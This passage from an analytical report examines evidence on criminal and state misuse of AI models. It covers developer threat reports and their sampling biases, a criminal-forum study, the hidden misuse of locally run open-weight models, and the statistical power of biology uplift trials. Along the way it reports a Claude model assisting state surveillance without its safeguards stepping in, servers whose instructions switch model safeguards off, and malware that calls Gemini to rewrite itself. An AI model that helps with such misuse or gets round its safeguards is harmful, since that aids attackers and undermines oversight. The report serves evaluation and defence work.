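The rating therefore applies to the whole campaign, most of which was human work. An evaluator who used Category 5 to measure ChatGPT's contribution would greatly overstate it. Some of the successes also come from the operators' own reports to their bosses, which they had reason to exaggerate.

### Why the published cases are a skewed sample

Without totals for the misuse Anthropic detects or the accounts it checks, readers can't calculate a rate of misuse from these cases. If a company described ten cases one year and twenty the next, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators. An ITPro headline quoted Google's researchers as saying "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", but this is an assumption, so it doesn't provide a rate either.

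In one partial exception, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The published biology cases look very different from this mostly civilian research.

The preference for novelty also leaves routine crime underreported. A gang that copies last year's scam might cost its victims more than any hacker in the report, but it would make a less interesting case study. Anthropic says the dating apps used no new technique of misuse, and they seem to have been included because of their size.

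The misusers a company finds depend partly on where it looks. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and it bans people who connect from there through intermediaries. Some of its investigations began with enforcement of that rule, so the large number of Chinese, Russian and Iranian cases partly reflects how it enforces its policies. A fraudster in a permitted country with a normal account and a valid credit card would be harder to notice.

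Careless offenders are easier to catch. Anthropic observes that people who openly state a harmful purpose are often not very sophisticated, while skilled offenders split up their requests or disguise them. This bias may make Google more likely to detect attacks that use AI, because automated attack tools give up stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, while a patient human intruder might leave fewer.

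No developer sees a whole operation. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to edit pictures and suggest replies for its human workers, and a model running on an offender's own computer may leave no record with any company. Developers also often don't learn what happened in the real world. Anthropic knows that a weapons group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, because the group came back to Claude within hours to ask what had gone wrong. If the test had succeeded, the group might not have mentioned it.

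Companies also have commercial interests in what they publish. In its report, Anthropic accuses seven competing Chinese AI laboratories of secretly copying Claude. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the threat alongside Google AI Threat Defense, a product for countering it. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) points out that Google both makes a model that attackers use and defends against those attackers.

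These interests don't all lead developers to exaggerate. Anthropic admitted that Claude helped with Chinese state surveillance across many sessions without its safeguards intervening. A company that only wanted to look safe would have left that out, though Anthropic could still choose which failures to admit.

### What outsiders can check

Hanna and Bender's complaint that companies keep their data secret applies strongly to misuse reports. Outsiders cannot read the conversations and often cannot identify the victims. When Google announced in May 2026 that it had stopped criminals from using AI to exploit an unknown flaw, it "shared limited information about the attackers and the target", according to Fortune (2026). Companies have good reasons for such secrecy, including victims' privacy and the risk of teaching others the method, but it means readers have to rely on the company's word.

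Outside sources support some details. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that stole information from hotel guests, and Microsoft had published a report on the same method in July 2026. Google and Anthropic both name PentAGI, a publicly available tool that uses AI agents to attack computer systems. Anthropic also published web addresses and app names from the dating network, so other investigators can search their own records for them.

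This evidence supports the claim that the attacks and tools are real, but it reveals much less about Claude's role in them. Microsoft could see what reached a victim's device, but only Anthropic could see what the hackers asked Claude to do. News stories add little independent support when journalists are summarising Anthropic's own report. An outside auditor with access to a random sample of banned accounts could check the reported facts and Anthropic's choice of cases.

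### What criminals say to one another

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) looks for AI's effects without relying on any developer. The researchers, from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, studied what criminals write online using CrimeBB, an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages collected over more than 15 years. They combined large-scale data with qualitative analysis and compared their findings with two possible futures.

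In the more disruptive future, called the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person buys a "gang in a box" that automates the jobs now done by several criminal businesses. In the milder one, "Vibercrime", chatbots help beginners write code but leave the criminal economy largely unchanged.

They found little sign of the first and thought even the second might overstate what had happened so far. Skilled people used AI for routine programming tasks such as checking errors and looking up commands. Beginners got little from it because they could already download ready-made attack programs. Beginners also valued the companionship and status that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot could not give them. AI had made more difference in businesses that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results, running social-media bots and some kinds of romance scam.

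The theory behind the study helps explain why better code might not produce much more crime. Hughes and colleagues treat criminal groups as small start-ups, which have to overcome barriers to entry, find a way to grow, and deal with bottlenecks, defenders and competitors. In many criminal businesses the bottleneck is tedious work such as managing customers and turning stolen goods into cash, and a model that writes excellent malware would not remove it. Evaluators who test only the technical part of a crime could therefore misjudge a model's effect. A model could do well on the test but barely increase crime, or do badly and still save a fraudster hours of administrative work.

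Hughes and colleagues also found signs that developers' safeguards were limiting new harms. Most of the AI use they saw involved ordinary commercial products, and special "dark" chatbots played little role. That gives developers some influence over this kind of crime and a reason to test for it.

Forum posts are also incomplete evidence. Skilled criminals may keep a profitable method to themselves or discuss it only in private groups, while others boast about tools they barely use. Successful use of AI could also go unrecorded, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot no longer needs to ask the forum. Hughes and colleagues found AI replacing this kind of everyday help, so the users who post least may be among those most satisfied with AI.

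### Do the two kinds of evidence conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two sources cover different people. Hughes and colleagues studied the "cybercrime underground" and left out organised crime groups and governments. Many of Anthropic's cases involve spies, state contractors and weapons engineers, who would have no reason to post on these forums.

The rarity of advanced use could explain more of the difference between developers' reports and research on offenders' forums. If 100 of 100,000 offenders ran attacks with AI agents, a developer could fill several reports with those 100 people. A researcher reading the forums would still be right that AI had changed little for nearly everyone else.

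The forum study also covers an earlier stage of adoption, so it is weak evidence against Google's November finding. Hughes and colleagues describe their data as early, and much of it probably predates the period covered by Anthropic's report, which starts in December 2025. In early 2026, Google itself was still describing AI mainly as a way for attackers to work faster.

The two sources agree on romance scams. The dating apps were a high-volume business that handed repetitive conversation to AI, much like the schemes where Hughes and colleagues saw the most AI adoption.

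Anthropic and Hughes et al. disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Anthropic writes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", while Hughes et al. found that AI mostly helped people who were already skilled. Anthropic's cases give mixed support to its claim. The weapons engineers in them already had expertise, and one of the two undergraduates had worked as an intern at a security company. But Anthropic also found data thieves who often did not understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to Claude. Those thieves might have been incapable of the crime without AI, or they might have bought a ready-made tool and managed nearly as well. To find out, investigators would need to know what the thieves could do before they had Claude, but the record of their conversations begins only after they started using it.

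## Misuse of open-weight and locally run models

Offenders who run an open-weight model on their own computers need no account and send nothing to the company that trained it, so the company has no logs to search, no automated filter to flag misuse and no account to ban. Any conversations the software saves are on the offender's own disk.

Other arrangements leave part of the record missing:

- **Resellers.** The developer sees the requests, but they arrive under the reseller's account, mixed with those of other customers. Thieves supply this trade too. Google found a black market in access to commercial models, fed by keys stolen from poorly secured AI tools. A log of requests made with a stolen key leads to the key's owner, not the thief.
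- **Services that retain no data.** A filter can still block a request as it arrives. But investigators cannot go back later and read weeks of conversations together.
- **Companies that host other developers' open-weight models.** The host may keep a log, but the developer doesn't see it, and the host may have nobody looking for misuse.

### How missing logs distort the count

Suppose criminals commit 1,000 offences with AI in a year, half of them with hosted models and half with local ones. These figures are invented:

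| | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 500 | 500 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 1% |
| Cases detected | 100 | 5 |
| Share of detected cases | 95% | 5% |

Suppose hosted and local models are each misused 500 times, and observers detect 20% of the hosted cases (100) and 1% of the local ones (5). Going by detected cases alone, they would conclude that 95% of misuse happens on hosted models, when the true share is 50%. They could correct the error by dividing each count by its detection rate, but nobody knows the rate for local models. Five detected cases would imply 100 actual ones if the rate were 5%, and 5,000 if it were 0.1%. Even if observers knew the rate was exactly 1%, chance alone would make five detections compatible with anything from about 160 to 1,170 cases.

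The same bias can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If a new filter drove half of the hosted offenders to local models, investigators would detect 50 hosted cases and seven or eight local ones. Detected misuse would fall by about 45%, even though criminals would still commit 1,000 offences.

### Traces of local use

Without logs, researchers must look for indirect signs. The largest studies count servers that run Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Some owners leave these servers open to strangers, usually by mistake. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for such servers from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses, but never more than 17,000 on one day. Of all the addresses, 26.4% appeared on only one day. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning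 company Censys, counted 175,108 servers over 293 days. At least 201 had instructions that switched off the model's safeguards.

An executive at SentinelOne, the security company behind SentinelLABS, compared this unmonitored computing power to an iceberg and called some of its use "obviously criminal", according to Carrier Management (2026). The scans do not measure criminal use, however. They found 201 servers with safeguards switched off, about 0.1% of the total, which is not in itself an offence. SentinelLABS considers 201 a lower bound. The scans would also miss a careful offender's model, because a standard installation of Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on.

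Malware that calls a language model while it runs is more direct evidence of crime. In November 2025, Google reported the first such programs in active operations. According to *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, they included PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state hacking group APT28 used in live operations, and PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that called Google's Gemini model for help rewriting itself. A later family, HONESTCUE, also called Gemini. Investigators can find such programs on a victim's machine without help from an AI company. But Google is especially well placed to notice malware that calls its own model, and an offender who uses a local model to write ordinary malware leaves no such call to find.

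A seized computer is the closest substitute for a provider's log, because it may contain the model and the saved conversations. But police seize computers only from people they have caught, and a case can take years to reach court. Prosecutors who can prove a theft without AI evidence also have little reason to establish which model wrote the emails used to commit it. Court records can therefore show that some offenders use local models, but they are poor evidence of how many do.

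Criminal forums provide earlier signs of misuse. In June 2026 a security consultant said that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), as a hacking tool, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions show interest but don't show that any attack succeeded.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

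Criminals have less reason to use local models if hosted ones are much better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability between open-weight and closed models on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only publicly available models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

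The gap in hacking ability is wider. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry reached a similar figure for Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published in December 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, and the model matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks, which put it about five months behind. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

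How far open models appear to lag depends on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to public benchmarks.

A few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint assessment of the earlier Kimi K3's hacking skills. The model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

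Most people cannot run the best open-weight models at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the three-trillion-parameter class (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Even if each parameter were compressed to half a byte, the model would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An offender would have to rent servers, which creates a payment record, or use a hosting company. The exposed Ollama servers mostly run much smaller models. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often on them takes up 271 megabytes and could hardly plan an intrusion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The lag for someone working at home may therefore be closer to a year than to three months.

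### Is much misuse hidden?

Detected misuse is a floor, because investigators never find every case. The disagreement is about how much lies above it.

Much misuse of open-weight models plausibly goes unobserved, because many crimes don't need the best model. In a study by Gressel and colleagues, the AI agent that gained volunteers' trust ran on models from early 2025 or before, and open-weight models have since improved a great deal. They can also do some serious hacking. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models are often cheaper, too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models.

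On the other hand, criminals steal API keys and pay resellers to use hosted models when they could download an open-weight model for free. The sellers of Xanthorox, a criminal AI service, advertised it as private and self-hosted, but Google found that it relied on commercial models. Hosted models are generally stronger and need no special hardware, and a criminal who loses an account can often get another.

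The Xanthorox case is weaker evidence than it looks because one of the models behind it was Gemini, and Google would have found it harder to investigate a service that really was self-hosted. Two studies that don't depend on a provider's logs are more convincing. Hughes and colleagues found mostly mainstream commercial products in their forum study, and the 34 scam insiders who described their daily AI use to Gressel and colleagues named ChatGPT.

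Both studies, however, largely describe a time before the strongest open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the celebrated open-weight model released in January 2025, but they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If honest customers now have good reason to switch to open-weight models, criminals do too, and they would also avoid being banned. It is reasonable to think criminals mostly used hosted models in 2025, but risky to assume they still did in late 2026.

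To settle the question, investigators would need to start from crimes, as Google can through Mandiant, rather than from AI accounts. If firms that investigate computer break-ins published how often they found signs of hosted and local models, their figures would depend much less on providers' logs. Police could also examine a random sample of computers seized from fraudsters and hackers, whether or not the owners were suspected of using AI.

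Researchers could use two independent lists of cases to estimate how many cases are on neither list. Suppose police found 40 crimes involving local models, a security firm found 30, and six crimes were on both lists. The police would have found six of the firm's 30 cases, or 20%. If their 40 cases were also 20% of all cases, the total would be about 200. This estimate would be too low if conspicuous crimes were more likely to appear on both lists.

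Researchers could also compare the misuse that providers detect with the crime that victims report after a strong open-weight model is released. If detected misuse fell at several providers while reported crime stayed the same, offenders might have moved to local models or become better at hiding on hosted ones. Researchers would need evidence from seized computers or malware to tell which had happened.

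### What this means for testing

Testing before release matters most when developers cannot monitor how a model is used afterwards. Evaluators of open-weight models cannot wait for evidence of actual misuse, because a developer cannot recall published weights and may never hear about the misuse. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability that causes $10 million of harm a month. If the developer hosts the model and blocks the misuse after two months, the harm totals $20 million. If people use downloaded copies for three years, it totals $360 million. A test that led the developer to remove the capability before release would prevent 18 times as much harm in the second case.

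Those tests should measure what the model can do without its safeguards. A hosting company's filters and bans do not come with the weights, and AISI warns that users can remove any safeguards that come with them. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely more on limiting the model's capability. According to Maier, Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attack code and reduced it before publishing the weights. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, though it might have done better without the reduction.

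Outside evaluators also need time to find problems and persuade a developer to act before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot gave them little time with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October 2026, 11 days before publishing the weights. The British and American institutes had managed to publish NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the date Moonshot had announced for Kimi K3's weights.

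The first open-weight model to reach a new level of capability deserves more testing effort than later models that only match it, because it may add a great deal of danger and they add little. Tests of closed models can help evaluators prepare for that first release. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed models in hacking, a hacking skill that testers find in a closed model today will probably be available for download within about half a year.

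AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and the lag could differ in biology. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks with potentially harmful uses. If someone made a request like the chikungunya one to a model running on their own computer, no developer would receive a warning.

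## How far uplift studies can stand in for missing data

Evaluators have no AI-assisted biological attacks to study, so they run experiments. People or models perform harmless tasks that resemble parts of an attack, and evaluators infer from the results how much AI would help a real attacker.

### From a quiz to an attack

| Stand-in | What evaluators observe | What they assume when they infer danger from it |
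|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | A model answers specialist questions | An untrained person could ask the right questions and notice wrong answers |
| Written plan | People draft a plan and experts grade it | The graders can tell what would fail, and the writer could carry out the plan by hand |
| Laboratory task | People attempt harmless procedures in an equipped laboratory | The dangerous version is about as hard, and an attacker could get the equipment, the materials and enough time |

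Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) calls written trials imperfect because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

Models do best on knowledge benchmarks, such as a virology test where one model scored about twice as high as specialists. But these questions are tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that biologists deal with every day.

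The grading can also be wrong. In one widely used test, models design DNA to get past suppliers' screening. Anthropic plans to stop reporting this test's results because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that would.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial, which ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with physical laboratory work of this kind. Four in five of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

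| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| A typical task, from pooled data | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The cell culture result is the best sign that AI helped. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, against 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that one result would look significant by chance.

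The pooled ratio comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted after seeing how few people finished. The model combines all five tasks, accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill, and predicts AI's effect on a similar task outside the trial. It gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the interval extends from a modest harm to more than a doubling of success.

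Participants who exchanged more text with the models did no better at cell culture than those who exchanged less. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### Why the null result is weak reassurance

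A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, and for that difference about 75 people per group were enough. Outside forecasters also expected too much. The median guess was 12% without AI and 27% with it, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

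Because only 6.6% of the internet group finished, the trial had much less power than planned. The standard formula for comparing two proportions shows how many people it would have needed to detect a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%:

*n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

*n* is the number of people in each group, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the two completion rates. The value of *z₁* depends on how strict the test is, and *z₂* on the power required. The expression in square brackets is about 0.176, which divided by the squared difference between the rates (0.00436) gives about 40.5. With 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the squared term is 6.18 for a test of improvement only and 7.85 for a test of change in either direction. The trial, which had groups of 77 and 76, would therefore have needed about 250 people per group for the first test or 320 for the second.

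The study lacked statistical power mainly because the completion rate was low. If 18.8% of the internet group had finished, as planned, about 68 people per group would have been enough to detect a doubling with the one-sided test.

Hong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They calculate that the trial, given its size, had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

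An AI company could afford a larger trial. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 500 to 640 people would cost $6 million to $8 million. The total would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed, as one of the trial's researchers explained in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). Finding a team that can run a larger trial is harder than funding it. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year.

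### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Whether newer models would help novices more depends on why so few finished. A better chatbot might not help much if they lacked manual skill, but it could if the AI misled them.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before practical work, participants had to choose materials from a supplied list, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants as having requested the correct materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of the 77 succeeded.

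This raises the apparent success rate at the practical stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure may overstate novices' practical ability, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful in manual work. It does show that much of the failure occurred before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly worded questions.

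Newer models still make serious errors when planning whole experiments. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026), a test of planning in molecular biology, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a complete protocol. After ten attempts at each task, 14 of the 50 were still unsolved. Many of the failures were nearly correct, with errors that an experienced biologist would catch. Extra attempts therefore help a novice less, because a novice may not recognise the one that would work.

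Biologists also disagree about how long the practical skills take to learn. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people often conflate routine techniques, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, with diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, which can take years of experience. The paper also argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further, arguing that models can already guide motivated users through the development of biological weapons.

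The trial gives each side some support. More than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a mentor. About 93% of that group did not complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even though they were given a laboratory and all the materials. Novices can apparently learn individual techniques faster than many experts assumed, but combining them remains difficult.

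### Larger effects on paper

AI makes a much larger difference when the task is done entirely on a computer. Zhang found a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The study used eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

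The small sample consisted of ten people without a science background, who alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience, who mostly did one task each. A large ratio is also compatible with a low level of skill. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. These rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4 rather than 4.16, but either way, the novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

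The Zhang and Hong studies both used leading models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Differences between models are therefore unlikely to explain why AI raised accuracy about fourfold on computer-based tasks but success only about 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Because the studies measured different things, the gap can't be used to convert one result into the other, but it is a good reason not to treat success on computer-based tasks as a forecast of success in the laboratory.

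Developers nevertheless rely mostly on written work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial as of July 2025, though it did not count a 2024 OpenAI study of GPT-4. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with Claude Opus 4, its safeguards removed, scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained fewer fatal errors.

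Results from 2024 looked more reassuring. OpenAI's study of 100 people found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much since then.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctoral-level training but no weapons experience. They had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the six with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant despite the small groups.

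No participant wrote a complete protocol. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure, and the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. A plan with four of these errors would fail, as would one with seven, unless its author could find and correct them. Someone with laboratory experience might do that over several months, but a 16-hour exercise could not show this.

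Small groups also make it hard to compare models. The biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but each group had only ten people, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

### Results about older models

METR says companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding how to release it. A laboratory trial can take months. Four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, so neither had much chance to affect the results. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a leading model could do.

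METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check quicker tests. If a benchmark predicted laboratory success in several trials, evaluators could put more trust in its scores for a new model. At present they have one large trial, which is not enough to establish a pattern. Benchmarks also go out of date, because once models outscore the experts on most of them, a high score no longer helps to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

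The most serious gap is that, by early December 2026, no research group appeared to have published a trial of whether AI helps trained biologists in a physical laboratory. Reflection's laboratory trials for models more capable than Beam were at an early stage, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. METR explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and dangerous research needs closer supervision. Yet experts may need less help than novices to become dangerous, and the published biology cases involve working scientists.

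The nearest evidence is another planning exercise, a defensive one. Anthropic paired biologists with AI specialists and gave the teams 16 hours to plan, using Claude Mythos 5.1, how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had biologists from other fields. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one non-specialist team beat a specialist team on every measure.

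This result suggests that AI can make up for much of a biologist's missing specialist knowledge, at least on paper. The study does not measure uplift, because no team worked without AI. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried it that way.

### When tests cannot rule out danger

Developers can treat an inconclusive test as a reason to add safeguards or as a reason to wait. Anthropic took the first approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with filters that scan requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material.

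With trials of the current size, a company's default affects its decision about safeguards more than the trial result does. If a company waited for statistically significant uplift before adding safeguards, it would usually leave them off even if AI had doubled the odds of success, because the Active Site trial would have missed that effect nearly two times in three. If it instead kept safeguards until a trial ruled out a doubling, it would almost always keep them. The Active Site trial could not rule out a doubling even though the AI group completed the core sequence slightly less often than the other group.

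Anthropic's decisions since then have followed the cautious default. For Mythos Preview, it had said in advance that fewer than 1.8 fatal errors per protocol would be notable, and the biologists averaged 4.3, well above that. Anthropic still applied filters to the model, which had reached the company's thresholds on automated virology tests.

Under Anthropic's rules, "CB-1" models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. "CB-2" models could significantly help better-resourced teams make new ones, with consequences far beyond those of COVID-19. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

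That last admission sounds very close to the definition of CB-2. Anthropic had already acknowledged in April that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models gave "significant help" by making such teams more productive. It interprets the threshold as requiring a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise its rules to match. This interpretation is sensible in that a search engine also makes people more productive, but a company that interprets its own threshold as its models approach it has an obvious conflict of interest. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run more tests with people, develop new ones with outside groups and carry out independent risk assessments.

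Precaution also has drawbacks. For example, Fable 5's filters diverted biologists' harmless questions to a weaker model. METR argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. Good filters probably take teams of engineers months to build, and early use gives a company time to reduce false alarms.

### From uplift to harm

Even a perfect laboratory trial would measure only part of the danger. Someone must want to cause an attack, obtain equipment and materials, keep working through repeated failures, succeed in the laboratory, and then use the result. Some invented figures show how these requirements combine:

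- 1,000 people a year want to build a biological weapon.
- 5% of them start and keep going for months, which leaves 50.
- 10% of those obtain what they need, which leaves five.
- 1% of those succeed, which gives one success every 20 years on average.

If AI doubled success in the laboratory, there would be one attack every ten years. If it also doubled the share of attackers who persisted and the share who obtained materials, there would be one every two and a half years. The Active Site trial could detect only the laboratory effect, because the researchers supplied the materials and paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Real attackers would have no such support, though some might be far more determined than the participants.

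Small gains can also add up over a long task. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a novice has a 50% chance at each. All ten would succeed in about one of 1,000 attempts. If AI raised the chance at every step to 60%, they would all succeed in about six of 1,000. A trial of any single step would show the success rate rising by only a fifth. But if attackers always failed at one step and AI could not help with it, improving the other steps would make no difference.

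Forecasters expect harm to rise more slowly than uplift. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, and their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak roughly doubled. This may be partly because the question included laboratory accidents, which a more skilled novice attacker would not affect. These forecasts are opinions about how uplift affects harm, which nobody has observed. Anthropic likewise says that how much real danger follows from measured uplift depends on factors that "remain difficult to quantify".

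### What an upper limit can decide

An experiment can still guide a decision if it shows that uplift is below some level. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". By the formula used above, detecting a fivefold rise, from 6.6% to 33%, would take only about 25 people per group, so the trial would almost certainly have detected a rise that large.

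For novices and the models of mid-2025, a developer that would restrict its model only for a fivefold uplift could therefore have taken the result as a reason not to restrict it. The result would not support that decision if the developer were concerned about a doubling, because the interval extends to 2.62.

The limit applies to a ratio, so the added harm it implies also depends on how much harm there would be without AI. Suppose that attackers gained as much as the volunteers could have, and that novices without AI caused an expected loss of $10 million a year. A ratio of 2.62 would add about $16 million a year. If the expected loss without AI were $10 billion, the same ratio would add about $16 billion. The trial's baseline comes from students in a well-stocked laboratory, so it is useful for comparing later trials but not for estimating the harm attackers would cause without AI.

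An upper limit is most useful to a developer that can still change its safeguards after release. METR supports relying on periodic trials only where a developer could tighten safeguards after a bad result and where a few months of extra risk would be tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot tighten its safeguards afterward. It could instead look at trials of closed models with similar abilities, since those models usually appear some months earlier. But the Active Site trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, so an open-weight model might catch up before the results came out.

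## Whether structured expert judgement can fill the gap

A laboratory trial cannot show how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do, so evaluators have to ask experts for those numbers. In an ordinary meeting, a confident speaker can sway everyone else, and usually nobody checks the estimates afterwards. Structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting, checking and combining experts' numerical judgements, is meant to correct both faults.

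### Delphi and Cooke's method

A Delphi study questions people anonymously in several rounds:

1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
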